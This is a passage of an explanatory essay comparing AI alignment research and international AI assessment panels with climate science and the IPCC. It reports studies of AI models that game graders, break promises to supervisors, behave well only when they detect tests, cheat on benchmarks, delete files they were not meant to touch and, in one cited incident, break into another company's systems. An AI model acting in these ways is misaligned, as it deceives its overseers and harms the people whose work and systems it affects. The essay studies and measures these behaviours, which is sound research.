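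Confidence levels need a different fix, because they have no numbers to print beside them. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, published in January 2026, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues argue that IPCC authors often base confidence levels on their own judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. Their proposal covers research on whether climate policies have worked. Authors would start from systematic reviews, which search for and appraise all the relevant studies by a stated method, and would explain how the evidence led to each confidence level. Michael Mastrandrea, who was first author on the 2010 note, is a co-author of the paper.

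Medical researchers already use a method like this, called GRADE, to check a body of evidence for biased studies, inconsistent results, indirect relevance, imprecise estimates and selective publication. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for its February workshop suggests the panel could borrow from GRADE. A checklist would make it easier to see why two teams disagreed, though the teams would still have to judge how much each problem matters.

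The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its sixth assessment, and the workshop paper cites it as the basis for confidence statements in the seventh. The panel's procedures are due for review, which would give governments a chance to change the scheme. But expert review of the first draft of the physical science report ran from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026), so its authors would receive any new rules partway through their work.

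## Studying future AI systems: what could take the place of a climate model

AI alignment researchers try to make AI models do what their developers and users intend. They can copy a model, change one thing and compare the copies, which climate scientists cannot do with the Earth. But alignment researchers most want to know about more capable models that do not exist yet. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, made testing present models a second priority because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

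AI researchers cannot observe future systems, just as climate scientists could not observe a world with doubled CO2. But climate scientists could calculate what that world would be like, because energy would still be conserved there. AI researchers have no accepted equations for using one model to calculate how its successor will behave. They have four partial substitutes, which the table compares using the questions climate scientists learned to ask about their own models.

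| Method | Established theory | Fitted or judged | A test it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model | Conservation laws, radiation | Clouds and other small-scale processes | Eruptions, ancient climates |
| AI model with a planted fault | None on how faults arise | The fault itself | Finding a fault planted in another way |
| Trend along a training run | Training strengthens what it rewards | The slope | A later AI model, or another developer's |
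| Equations for training | The mathematics of selection | One or a few constants | Training runs done after the forecast |
| Risk model | The rules of probability | Nearly every number | A controlled trial of one step |

### Planted faults

Alignment researchers can check their methods on "model organisms", AI models in which they have planted a fault, just as Keeling checked his CO2 instrument against gas with a known CO2 concentration.

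Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used planted faults to train an auditor, an AI model that questions another model, the target, and reports its hidden behaviours. They wrote each hidden behaviour into the target's standing instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Under their first two scoring rules, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two audits of the same target, and included some targets with no hidden behaviour. Trained this way, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the stronger Opus 4.6, and hardly ever raised a false alarm.

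The auditor's skill also carried over to targets whose faults came from training instead of written instructions. But Rosu and Wang cite a benchmark, AuditBench, on which developers' current auditing systems largely fail against targets hardened to resist them. Even an auditor that catches every planted fault may miss faults that arose on their own, and nobody has a list of those to test it on.

### A trend along one training run

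Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a fault that nobody had planted. An AI model is reward-seeking, in their sense, to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, such an AI model behaves exactly like a well-aligned one. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the beliefs:

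1. Generate thousands of fake articles and memos in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the AI model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses the style.

The measure is

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

where R₁ is how often the style appears when the grader supposedly prefers it, R₂ is how often it appears when the grader supposedly prefers the opposite, and logit p means ln(p/(1 − p)). The logarithm keeps the measure from flattening out when a style is already very common or very rare.

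They applied this to four checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They made 36 retrained versions of each checkpoint and gave them 14 coding tests. Averaged over the tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to any authority's wishes.

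In another test, the AI model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This table gives the share of cases in which it did so, with the gaps calculated from those shares:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
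| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues had first checked the method on three AI models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On three other tests, the AI model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that AI model rather than to the method, and they have some separate evidence that it learned its planted preference least well of the three. But an AI model that may not have learned its planted preference is a poor test of the method.

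They expect reward-seeking to increase in future AI models, but they are extrapolating from four points on one training run, and the rise was weak or uncertain on two of the four tests they examined most closely. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an AI model whose developer published checkpoints from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it cannot overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to treat the trend as a general law. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, and scores improved on over 80% of more than 50 alignment benchmarks. More training can evidently make alignment better or worse, depending on what the grader rewards.

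### Equations for training

A theory that predicted the direction would be more useful than a trend, and several groups have borrowed one from population genetics. In 1970 George Price showed that selection changes the average of a trait in proportion to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. If a grader's score replaces reproductive success, the same mathematics describes reinforcement learning.

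Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used this to predict what happens when a developer changes the grader. Their forecast is

Δs ≈ κ × Cov(f, Δr)

where f is a feature of an answer, such as the number of headings, Δs is the change in its average, Δr is how much the edit alters each answer's score, and κ is a constant fitted to training runs. Suppose an AI model gives four answers to one question, with 0, 4, 8 and 12 headings, and the new grader changes their scores by +0.6, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. The covariance is −2. If κ is 1.5, the average should fall by three headings.

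The group fixed its forecasts before starting 54 training runs on an AI model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. From each of six starting points, they ran nine copies with the same weights and questions, eight with altered graders and one with a placebo. The forecasts gave a consistent direction for 20 changes, and all 20 were correct. They explained 82% of the change in behaviour. Under a rule set in advance, the group left out two of the altered graders because the answers had grown so long that many hit the length limit. The 82% therefore excludes the runs that went furthest off course. For three real upgrades of the grader, with κ fixed at its earlier value, the forecast explained 66% of the change.

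They also tested how long a forecast stays accurate. They predicted which edits would most reduce unearned reward, the gap between the grader's score and that of stronger judges. Over the first 30 training steps, the predicted ranking closely matched the actual one, with a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, although the real upgrades kept their order. In this respect the method is more like a weather forecast than a climate projection, because it needs a detailed sample of the present state and can fail once that state has changed.

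*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a longer forecast, from the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning begins. If a behaviour appears in a share π of answers, its log-odds L change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

where g is the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives and κη is a single constant, fitted to one run. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a behaviour in half of all answers and 0.0099 for one in a hundred, so the rarer behaviour starts to spread about 25 times more slowly.

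Rare behaviours are also hard to measure. Wang and colleagues sampled 3,200 answers at each starting point. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 73% chance of not appearing in such a sample, and researchers cannot calculate a covariance for a behaviour they have not seen. This is a serious limit because the equations describe selection among behaviours that an AI model already shows, while the worry about more capable models is partly about behaviours that today's models do not show.

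*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses Price's equation to track traits that spread even though the training never targeted them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been qualitative. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis and describes a toy mathematical model in which the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over.

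A laboratory could test this prediction by training some copies of an AI model on ten kinds of task and others on a thousand, using the same amount of computing, and measuring reward-seeking in both groups by Højmark's method. If the copies with more varied training were no more reward-seeking than the others, that would be evidence against the theory.

Even a success would concern existing AI models. No one appears to have made an alignment counterpart to the Pinatubo forecast by recording a prediction before a newer AI model appeared and then checking it against that model. The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest, but its forecast was for the same small model 200 steps later.

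### Chains of estimated probabilities

Risk models are meant to estimate harm to society, which depends on much more than an AI model's behaviour. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these models. To estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, a modeller multiplies the number of attempts each year by the probability that each step of an attack succeeds and by the cost of a successful attack. Experts then use benchmarks to help judge how much AI raises each number.

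Suppose a risk model gives each of an attack's five steps a 50% chance of success. The whole attack then has about a 3% chance of succeeding. If the true figure for every step is 40%, that chance falls to 1%, and if it is 60%, it rises to nearly 8%. The estimates may all be wrong in the same direction, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Modellers who treat the steps as independent instead expect some of the errors to cancel. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related in this way, and most current risk models assume that none are.

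Engineers have estimated the risk of nuclear accidents in a similar way since the 1970s. They can divide a reactor into parts, such as pumps and valves, with known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can do this with an AI model, which has no such parts and no long history of failures. They recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

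Nobody can check the final number against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened and the estimate is meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing single steps of the risk model. Researchers could give an AI model to some novice hackers but not others, then compare the difference between the groups with what the risk model had assumed. Climate scientists similarly tested the water vapour feedback after the Pinatubo eruption, though they could not test climate sensitivity as a whole.

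Workshop participants also favoured running several risk models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. This would show which assumptions affect the results most. But if the risk models rely on the same few experts and benchmarks, their agreement will be weak evidence, for the same reason as agreement among related climate models. Some groups already use AI models to simulate the experts. This could bias every estimate in the same way, and it means that some of the evidence about AI systems comes from the systems being assessed.

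### How AI models differ from the climate as an object of study

Carbon dioxide absorbs the same wavelengths today as it did when Tyndall studied it, but developers replace their AI models every few months. By the time Højmark and colleagues published their results on o3, OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6. Research on how training works may stay relevant for longer than research on how one AI model behaves, since reinforcement learning has outlasted many AI models. Fast replacement also lets researchers test their predictions more often. Hansen's 1988 projection took decades to check, whereas a forecast about the next AI model could be checked within a year.

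An AI model may change its behaviour when it is measured, whereas the atmosphere does not. Højmark and colleagues show one AI model reasoning that it should side with users because graders will reward that answer, and another, GPT-5.5, treating the conflict between grader and user as a test. They therefore planted beliefs through training instead of stating them in the task. They searched the transcripts and found no clear case of an AI model doubting the planted beliefs. Researchers can also monitor an AI model's internal activity. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.8, it found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the task nor the AI model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Neither method is sure to work on a more capable AI model, which might be better at recognising implanted beliefs.

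Anyone with a thermometer can measure the climate, but researchers could get o3's checkpoints only from OpenAI. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that outside organisations should routinely assess training runs. Openly released models partly solve the access problem. With Olmo 3, a student on a course was able to attempt a replication within months. However, the best open models are less capable than the leading closed ones, and researchers most need access to the most capable models.

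However, researchers can rerun an AI model's training. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small AI model 60 times with the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own rewards. The resulting models were very different, and some claimed to have feelings. It was a toy project, but it directly measured the spread of outcomes that chance alone produces, which climate scientists have to estimate from simulations. Wang and colleagues' placebo runs come close to the experiment with two identical Earths. Developers could do the same with a large AI model if they were willing to pay for the extra training, but they would have to build the model first.

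## Comparing alignment techniques under a common protocol

Most published comparisons of alignment techniques rank finished AI models, which also differ in size, data and many stages of training. A ranking can help a customer choose a product, but it can't show which technique made the top-ranked model safer. To find that out, researchers have to copy the same starting models and train each copy with a different technique. Unlike a ranking, this design resembles a climate intercomparison, with the techniques in place of the climate models and the shared starting models in place of the shared experiment.

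In an IBM study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) asked three open language models harmful questions and scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (most harmful). They tested each model's base version and then its "instruct" version, which the developer had trained to follow instructions. The score fell from 0.31 to 0.02 for Llama and from 0.45 to 0.03 for Granite, but rose from 0.39 to 0.67 for Mistral. The three developers used different data and methods, so we cannot tell from these scores why Mistral's instruct version scored worse than its base version.

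### Five techniques on one starting model

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They started from LLaMA-7B, a small open AI model from 2023, after somebody had trained it to imitate good answers to ordinary instructions. They then applied five techniques:

- PPO trains a separate grader on people's preferences between answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the grader's score.
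- DPO does without the grader and trains the AI model directly to favour the preferred answer in each pair.
- KTO is a variant of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer.
- ORPO combines preference training with imitation.
- Best-of-N involves no further training of the AI model. It writes 16 answers, and PPO's grader picks one.

A larger AI model judged the answers for factual accuracy, safety, conciseness and whether a refusal came with helpful advice. The researchers measured diversity separately by calculating how much 16 answers to the same question differed. Human experts also judged 1,920 answers and agreed with the model on safety 98% of the time. This table shows the share of harmful requests that each version answered when it should not have. Only the first set of requests came from the same collection as the training data.

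| Technique | Familiar requests | New requests, set 1 | New requests, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17% | 58% | 91% |
| Best-of-N | 13% | 54% | 88% |
| ORPO | 7% | 39% | 50% |
| KTO | 5% | 31% | 37% |
| PPO | 6% | 18% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 2% | 13% | 3% |

ORPO and PPO did almost equally well on familiar requests, but on the second set of new requests ORPO failed half the time and PPO hardly ever did. Every version refused no more than about 2% of harmless requests, so the low failure rates did not come from refusing everything. But DPO's answers were often long-winded, and PPO was better at combining short answers with helpful refusals. Janiak and colleagues concluded that no technique was best at everything.

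Some of the improvement in the table may come from extra data rather than the techniques, because the starting model had not been trained on the safety examples used for the other versions. The comparison among the four trained versions is fairer, because they were all trained on the same data. The results also give only one figure for each technique, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs. DPO beat PPO on one set of new requests and lost on the other, and a second training run might have changed either result.

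The IBM study covered more starting models but a different kind of technique. It tested three "aligners", which are separate AI models that rewrite another model's answers. These are the results for the Granite base model, with the harm score averaged over plain questions and four kinds of disguised ones:

| Aligner | Rewritten answer judged less harmful | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.35 |
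| granite-aligner | 99–100% | 0.27 |
| w2s-aligner | 90–94% | 0.08 |
| ethical-aligner | 35–62% | 0.06 |

The aligners' order reverses from one column to the other, so a study that measured only answer quality would have recommended a different aligner from one that measured only resistance to attack. IBM's own granite-aligner rewrites an answer only if it first detects harm. When the attacker put the question in a simple letter-shifting cipher, the harm score was the same with this aligner as without it, probably because it failed to recognise those answers as harmful. The three AI models that compared the answers were not very reliable either. Their agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

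### Rankings of finished AI models

Comparisons of finished AI models have attracted far more attention than comparisons of alignment techniques. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that the tests covered four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, and that both companies relaxed some external safeguards for them. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. Each company used its own internal tests, so even this unusual cooperation did not produce a common protocol. The tests also could not show what made o3 more robust than GPT-4o.

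Gray Swan, a security company, does use one set of tests for everybody. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these benchmarks, which measures how often an AI model cheats on ordinary work. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an AI model that was supposed to free some storage space deleted a file another team was using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently one finished AI model behaves, but not whether the same training would produce an equally honest model again.

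Readers also cannot compare these rates with anyone else's. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured cheating on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, using its own definition. Its rates, which it called lower bounds, ranged from 7.8 to 14.1% across five AI models, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of UK AISI's runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's. The lower rate may reflect real progress, or Gray Swan's tasks may offer fewer temptations to cheat.

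### One AI model, three scores

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes tested how much such differences in method matter by giving the same AI model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same school mathematics questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores as 96.4, 94.8 and 89.9%. When the institutes shared their code, they found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final number differently. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, where the teams deliberately wrote different instructions, the scores were 82.7, 73.3 and 77.5%. Climate scientists were similarly surprised in the 1980s when radiation codes that supposedly contained the same physics gave different answers. The institutes discussed registering their methods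 before testing, which would have revealed some of the differences between them in advance.

A second exercise, the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), extended the work to more countries and languages. The third tested AI models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave two open AI models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Most changes, including removing a tool, rewording the instructions and doubling the permitted length, hardly affected the success rate, but more randomness in the output lowered it for one of the two models.

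Faults in the tests mattered more. Among failed runs, 13% for one AI model and 40% for the other showed signs of a problem such as a missing file or a broken connection. One puzzle gave a wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. AI models could sometimes work around these faults, so some of those runs would have failed anyway. Luck also mattered, since on about half the puzzles in the easier set, the same AI model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

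Another part of the exercise showed that a model can appear safe because it is less capable. In several tests, the AI models followed malicious instructions hidden in a file less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, not more careful, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and examined the public evidence on ten leading AI models. It found no single protocol that covered several aspects of safety and had been applied consistently to all ten. Some tests standardise one aspect, such as refusing harmful requests, but developers still allow attackers different numbers of attempts and use different judges. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, a developer that allows one attempt would report a 5% success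 rate, while one that allows ten would report about 40% for an equally safe model.

### A worked design

A hypothetical study could compare six techniques by applying each to five open starting models and running each combination three times, which would produce 90 trained models.

1. The organisers choose five open AI models from different developers and in at least two sizes, in the form they had before any alignment training.
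2. They choose six techniques: imitation of preferred answers, PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO, and one from a different family.
3. Every group uses the same preference data and the same amount of computing. The computing limit includes trial runs, because otherwise a technique could win just because its inventor spent longer adjusting it.
4. Each starting model also gets three controls, 15 in total. Three untouched copies would be identical, so the controls train for equally long on the same questions, imitating an answer picked at random from each pair. They see the same text but get no information about which answer people preferred.
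5. Before any training, every group scores the same finished AI model. Nobody continues until the scores agree.

All 105 AI models then take a short list of required tests:

| Required test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain and disguised | Resistance to misuse |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | Needless refusals |
| Questions based on a user's false belief | Flattery |
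| Tasks whose grader has a loophole | Cheating |
| The same tasks with and without signs of a test | Good behaviour only under observation |
| Mathematics, coding and instruction-following | Loss of ability |

The organisers publish half the questions and keep the other half hidden until the phase ends. Every group records each answer in the same format, with the technique, starting model, repeat number, settings, full text and verdict, so that outsiders can analyse all the results with one program. Groups must release everything, including failed training runs. People also check a sample of the judges' verdicts.

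### What the repeats and controls add

Suppose three repeats on one starting model give these rates of harmful answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 41% | 44% | 41% | 42% |
| Technique A | 10% | 12% | 26% | 16% |
| Technique B | 14% | 15% | 16% | 15% |

A and B perform about equally well on average, although a leaderboard that tested only the first run would put A ahead, by 10% to 14%. Because A sometimes goes badly wrong, a developer who can train a large AI model only once should probably prefer B.

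Comparing each result with its control separates a technique's effect from the safety of the starting model. Suppose that on another starting model, the rate of harmful answers is 12% for the control and 10% with technique B. A leaderboard would rank this version above the first one, which scored 15%, mostly because its starting model was already fairly safe. B lowered the rate by only 2 percentage points on this model, compared with 27 on the first.

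The design can also show how far a result is likely to carry over to a new AI model. If a technique's true effect varies by b points from one starting model to another, and chance in training shifts each measured effect by w points, the uncertainty of the average effect is

√(b²/m + w²/(mr))

with m starting models and r repeats. If b is 8 and w is 6, five starting models with three repeats give an uncertainty of 3.9 points. Thirty repeats would reduce it only to 3.6, but ten starting models with three repeats would bring it down to 2.8. Three repeats are therefore enough for this purpose, and any extra money should go on more starting models. Even so, the formula treats the five as a random sample of the AI models that people care about, which they are not.

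### Objections and replies

Once people care about a benchmark score, they start optimising for the score itself. AI models can do this too. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents solving benchmark tasks by obtaining information they were not supposed to have. Hiding the questions helps, and Gray Swan keeps its own private so that they don't end up in training data. But outsiders cannot audit hidden questions, as Ulurmak and Kurban point out. The organisers could publish the hidden questions after each phase and write new ones for the next, keeping a small fixed set so that results can be compared across phases. That would be expensive, and it would not stop researchers from favouring techniques that do well on this kind of test.

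AI models may also recognise a test and behave well only during it. If every copy of one starting model does this to the same extent, the comparison between techniques is still roughly fair. But if one technique trains its copies to recognise tests, that technique would look like the best of the six. The paired tasks in the design might expose this behaviour, but they are only a partial solution because a more capable AI model could recognise both tasks in a pair as tests.

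Open models may be a poor stand-in for the strongest ones. Researchers can partly check this by testing the techniques on starting models of two or more sizes. If the techniques rank differently on small and large models, researchers should not assume that the ranking holds for even larger ones. A consistent ranking would make that assumption more reasonable, though it could still be wrong. A laboratory could also run the protocol on its own unreleased starting model and publish only the answers and scores. This is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already let a competitor test their models, but they would have to train many copies that they could never sell.

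The techniques are related, much as climate models are. KTO adapts DPO, ORPO includes imitation, and best-of-N used PPO's grader. If they all reduce flattery, that is much weaker evidence than the same result from unrelated techniques, especially since they learned from the same preference data. The organisers can reserve places for other families of techniques, such as aligners. But the similarities between related techniques are useful for finding causes. Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO did badly on new requests because of the imitation it shares with the starting model's training. A protocol could test this by including versions with more and less imitation.

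The most serious objection is that fixing a protocol too early could hold back a young field. A list of required tests drawn up in 2024 would probably have concentrated on chat answers, and might have included no test for the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues later measured in o3. Researchers might also neglect techniques that don't fit the rules, as critics say has happened with CMIP. The best protection is to require very little. CMIP began with one experiment and added others over three decades. An alignment project could give each phase an end date, drop tests that no longer distinguish between techniques, and let any group add a technique or a test at its own expense. Even a small version would take time. Azmat and colleagues say that running large sets of benchmarks on several base models may take weeks.

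They also come closest to proposing such a project. They want their framework to become a common one and have released their code, but they ran the comparison themselves and did not plan for other groups to train AI models under shared rules. Ulurmak and Kurban call for fixed panels of AI model versions, stated numbers of attempts and tests that change over time. All of these would suit a common protocol, but they focus on evaluating AI models rather than comparing techniques. The government institutes have the most practice in running one test in several countries, but so far they have tested AI models that others had already trained.

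## Scientific panels on AI modelled on the IPCC

Even if AI researchers ran their experiments under common protocols, someone would still have to judge what the results support. In October 2023, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and several others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety to do this, modelled on the IPCC. Nobody set up that panel, but two other bodies now do much of the same work.

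The first grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the UK government commissioned a report on the science of advanced AI with support from 28 countries and the European Union. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led it from the start. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February.

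The United Nations moved more slowly. In September 2024, its expert advisers called for a panel modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly created one in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN panel for short, first met in March and published its preliminary report in July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Its next annual report is meant for a second such meeting, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

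The two bodies differ in scope. The UN panel assesses benefits as well as harms, in fields from farming to child safety, but the General Assembly excluded military uses. Bengio's team considers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. For the second edition, the team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work.

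Researchers have also tried to agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a conference in May 2026, lists the research problems that participants consider most urgent. This is easier than agreeing on findings, because people who expect opposite answers can still agree that a question matters.

### How the two bodies differ from the IPCC

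| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | Its elected officers, from nominations by governments and observer organisations | More than 30 writers work under the chair; governments nominate only advisers | The General Assembly appoints 40 experts for three years |
| Who reviews the drafts | Any expert who registers, then governments | Outside specialists, then advisers, companies and civil society groups | The members themselves, who plan to consult more widely |
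| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No | No |
| How often it reports | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year, with briefs in between |
| How it marks uncertainty | Defined scales for confidence and likelihood | Ordinary words in the summary, with forecasts and evidence gaps in the chapters | Ordinary words and a list of evidence gaps |

The last row matters most to readers who want to know how firm a finding is. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", without giving a probability for "likely". The UN panel does not define its terms either. Its members say they have "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (by "unilateral" they presumably mean "unanimous"), and none of them has to endorse every point. They name subjects on which they cannot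 yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effect on jobs, but a reader can't tell which of the other findings are the weakest.

In one of those findings, the UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If this continues, the panel writes, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Under the IPCC's guidance, the panel would give a range of times instead of "soon" and rate its confidence that the trend will last. For example, if an agent can now do eight hours of a programmer's work, reaching 80 hours, or two working weeks, would take 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower.

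The second edition of the report by Bengio's team goes further in this direction, with forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios range from stagnation to acceleration and resemble the emissions scenarios in CMIP, but nobody has an equivalent of a climate model to calculate how much harm would follow from each one.

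### Two definitions of losing control

The two bodies seem to disagree about whether people could lose control of AI. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", although they were improving in relevant ways. In July, the UN panel wrote: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking."

In September the UN panel devoted its first brief to an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside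 a laboratory.

Some of the evidence changed in the seven months between the February report and the September brief, but so did the definition of loss of control. The February report defines it as an AI system operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The September brief defines it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so it does not meet the first definition, but it might meet the second. Climate scientists have estimated the same quantity, the warming from doubled CO2, since before 1979, so readers know that a new estimate does not reflect a new definition.

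Agreement between the two bodies would also be weak evidence, as it is between related climate models, because they share many people and sources. Bengio leads one and helps to lead the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the other body's report. The UN panel also cites that report for several of its main points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers.

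### How close should governments be?

Before the UN panel existed, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued that no single process could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted, and so proposed two bodies. Governments are more likely to accept a text they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the conclusions. The paper drew on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and the University of Oxford.

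They therefore wanted the UN to run a slow process like the IPCC's, with governments closely involved, while independent scientists outside the UN wrote a yearly report on the most advanced AI. That report would need a permanent host. They considered the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, and found none ideal. The OECD had the best record of producing technical reports, for example, but China is not a member.

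They also considered a UN committee on radiation, UNSCEAR. The General Assembly appoints its scientists, and governments comment on the drafts without approving them. The group thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

The UN nevertheless chose something closer to the radiation committee than to the IPCC. Scientists now write two yearly reports, and governments approve neither. The UN gained speed but gave up what Pouget and colleagues considered its greatest strength, the ability to bring governments to accept a finding. The IPCC's recent record makes this choice easier to defend, because a yearly AI report could not stay on schedule if six meetings failed to settle its timetable.

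Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains the choice in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, all the member governments meet to decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

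Oweke warns that scientists lose credibility if they are too close to governments and may be ignored if they are completely cut off from them. Clear rules would also help with ordinary mistakes. The UN panel states in its summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body of the same report gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. This slip is harmless, but the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers showed how much trouble a mistake can cause when there is no procedure for correcting it.

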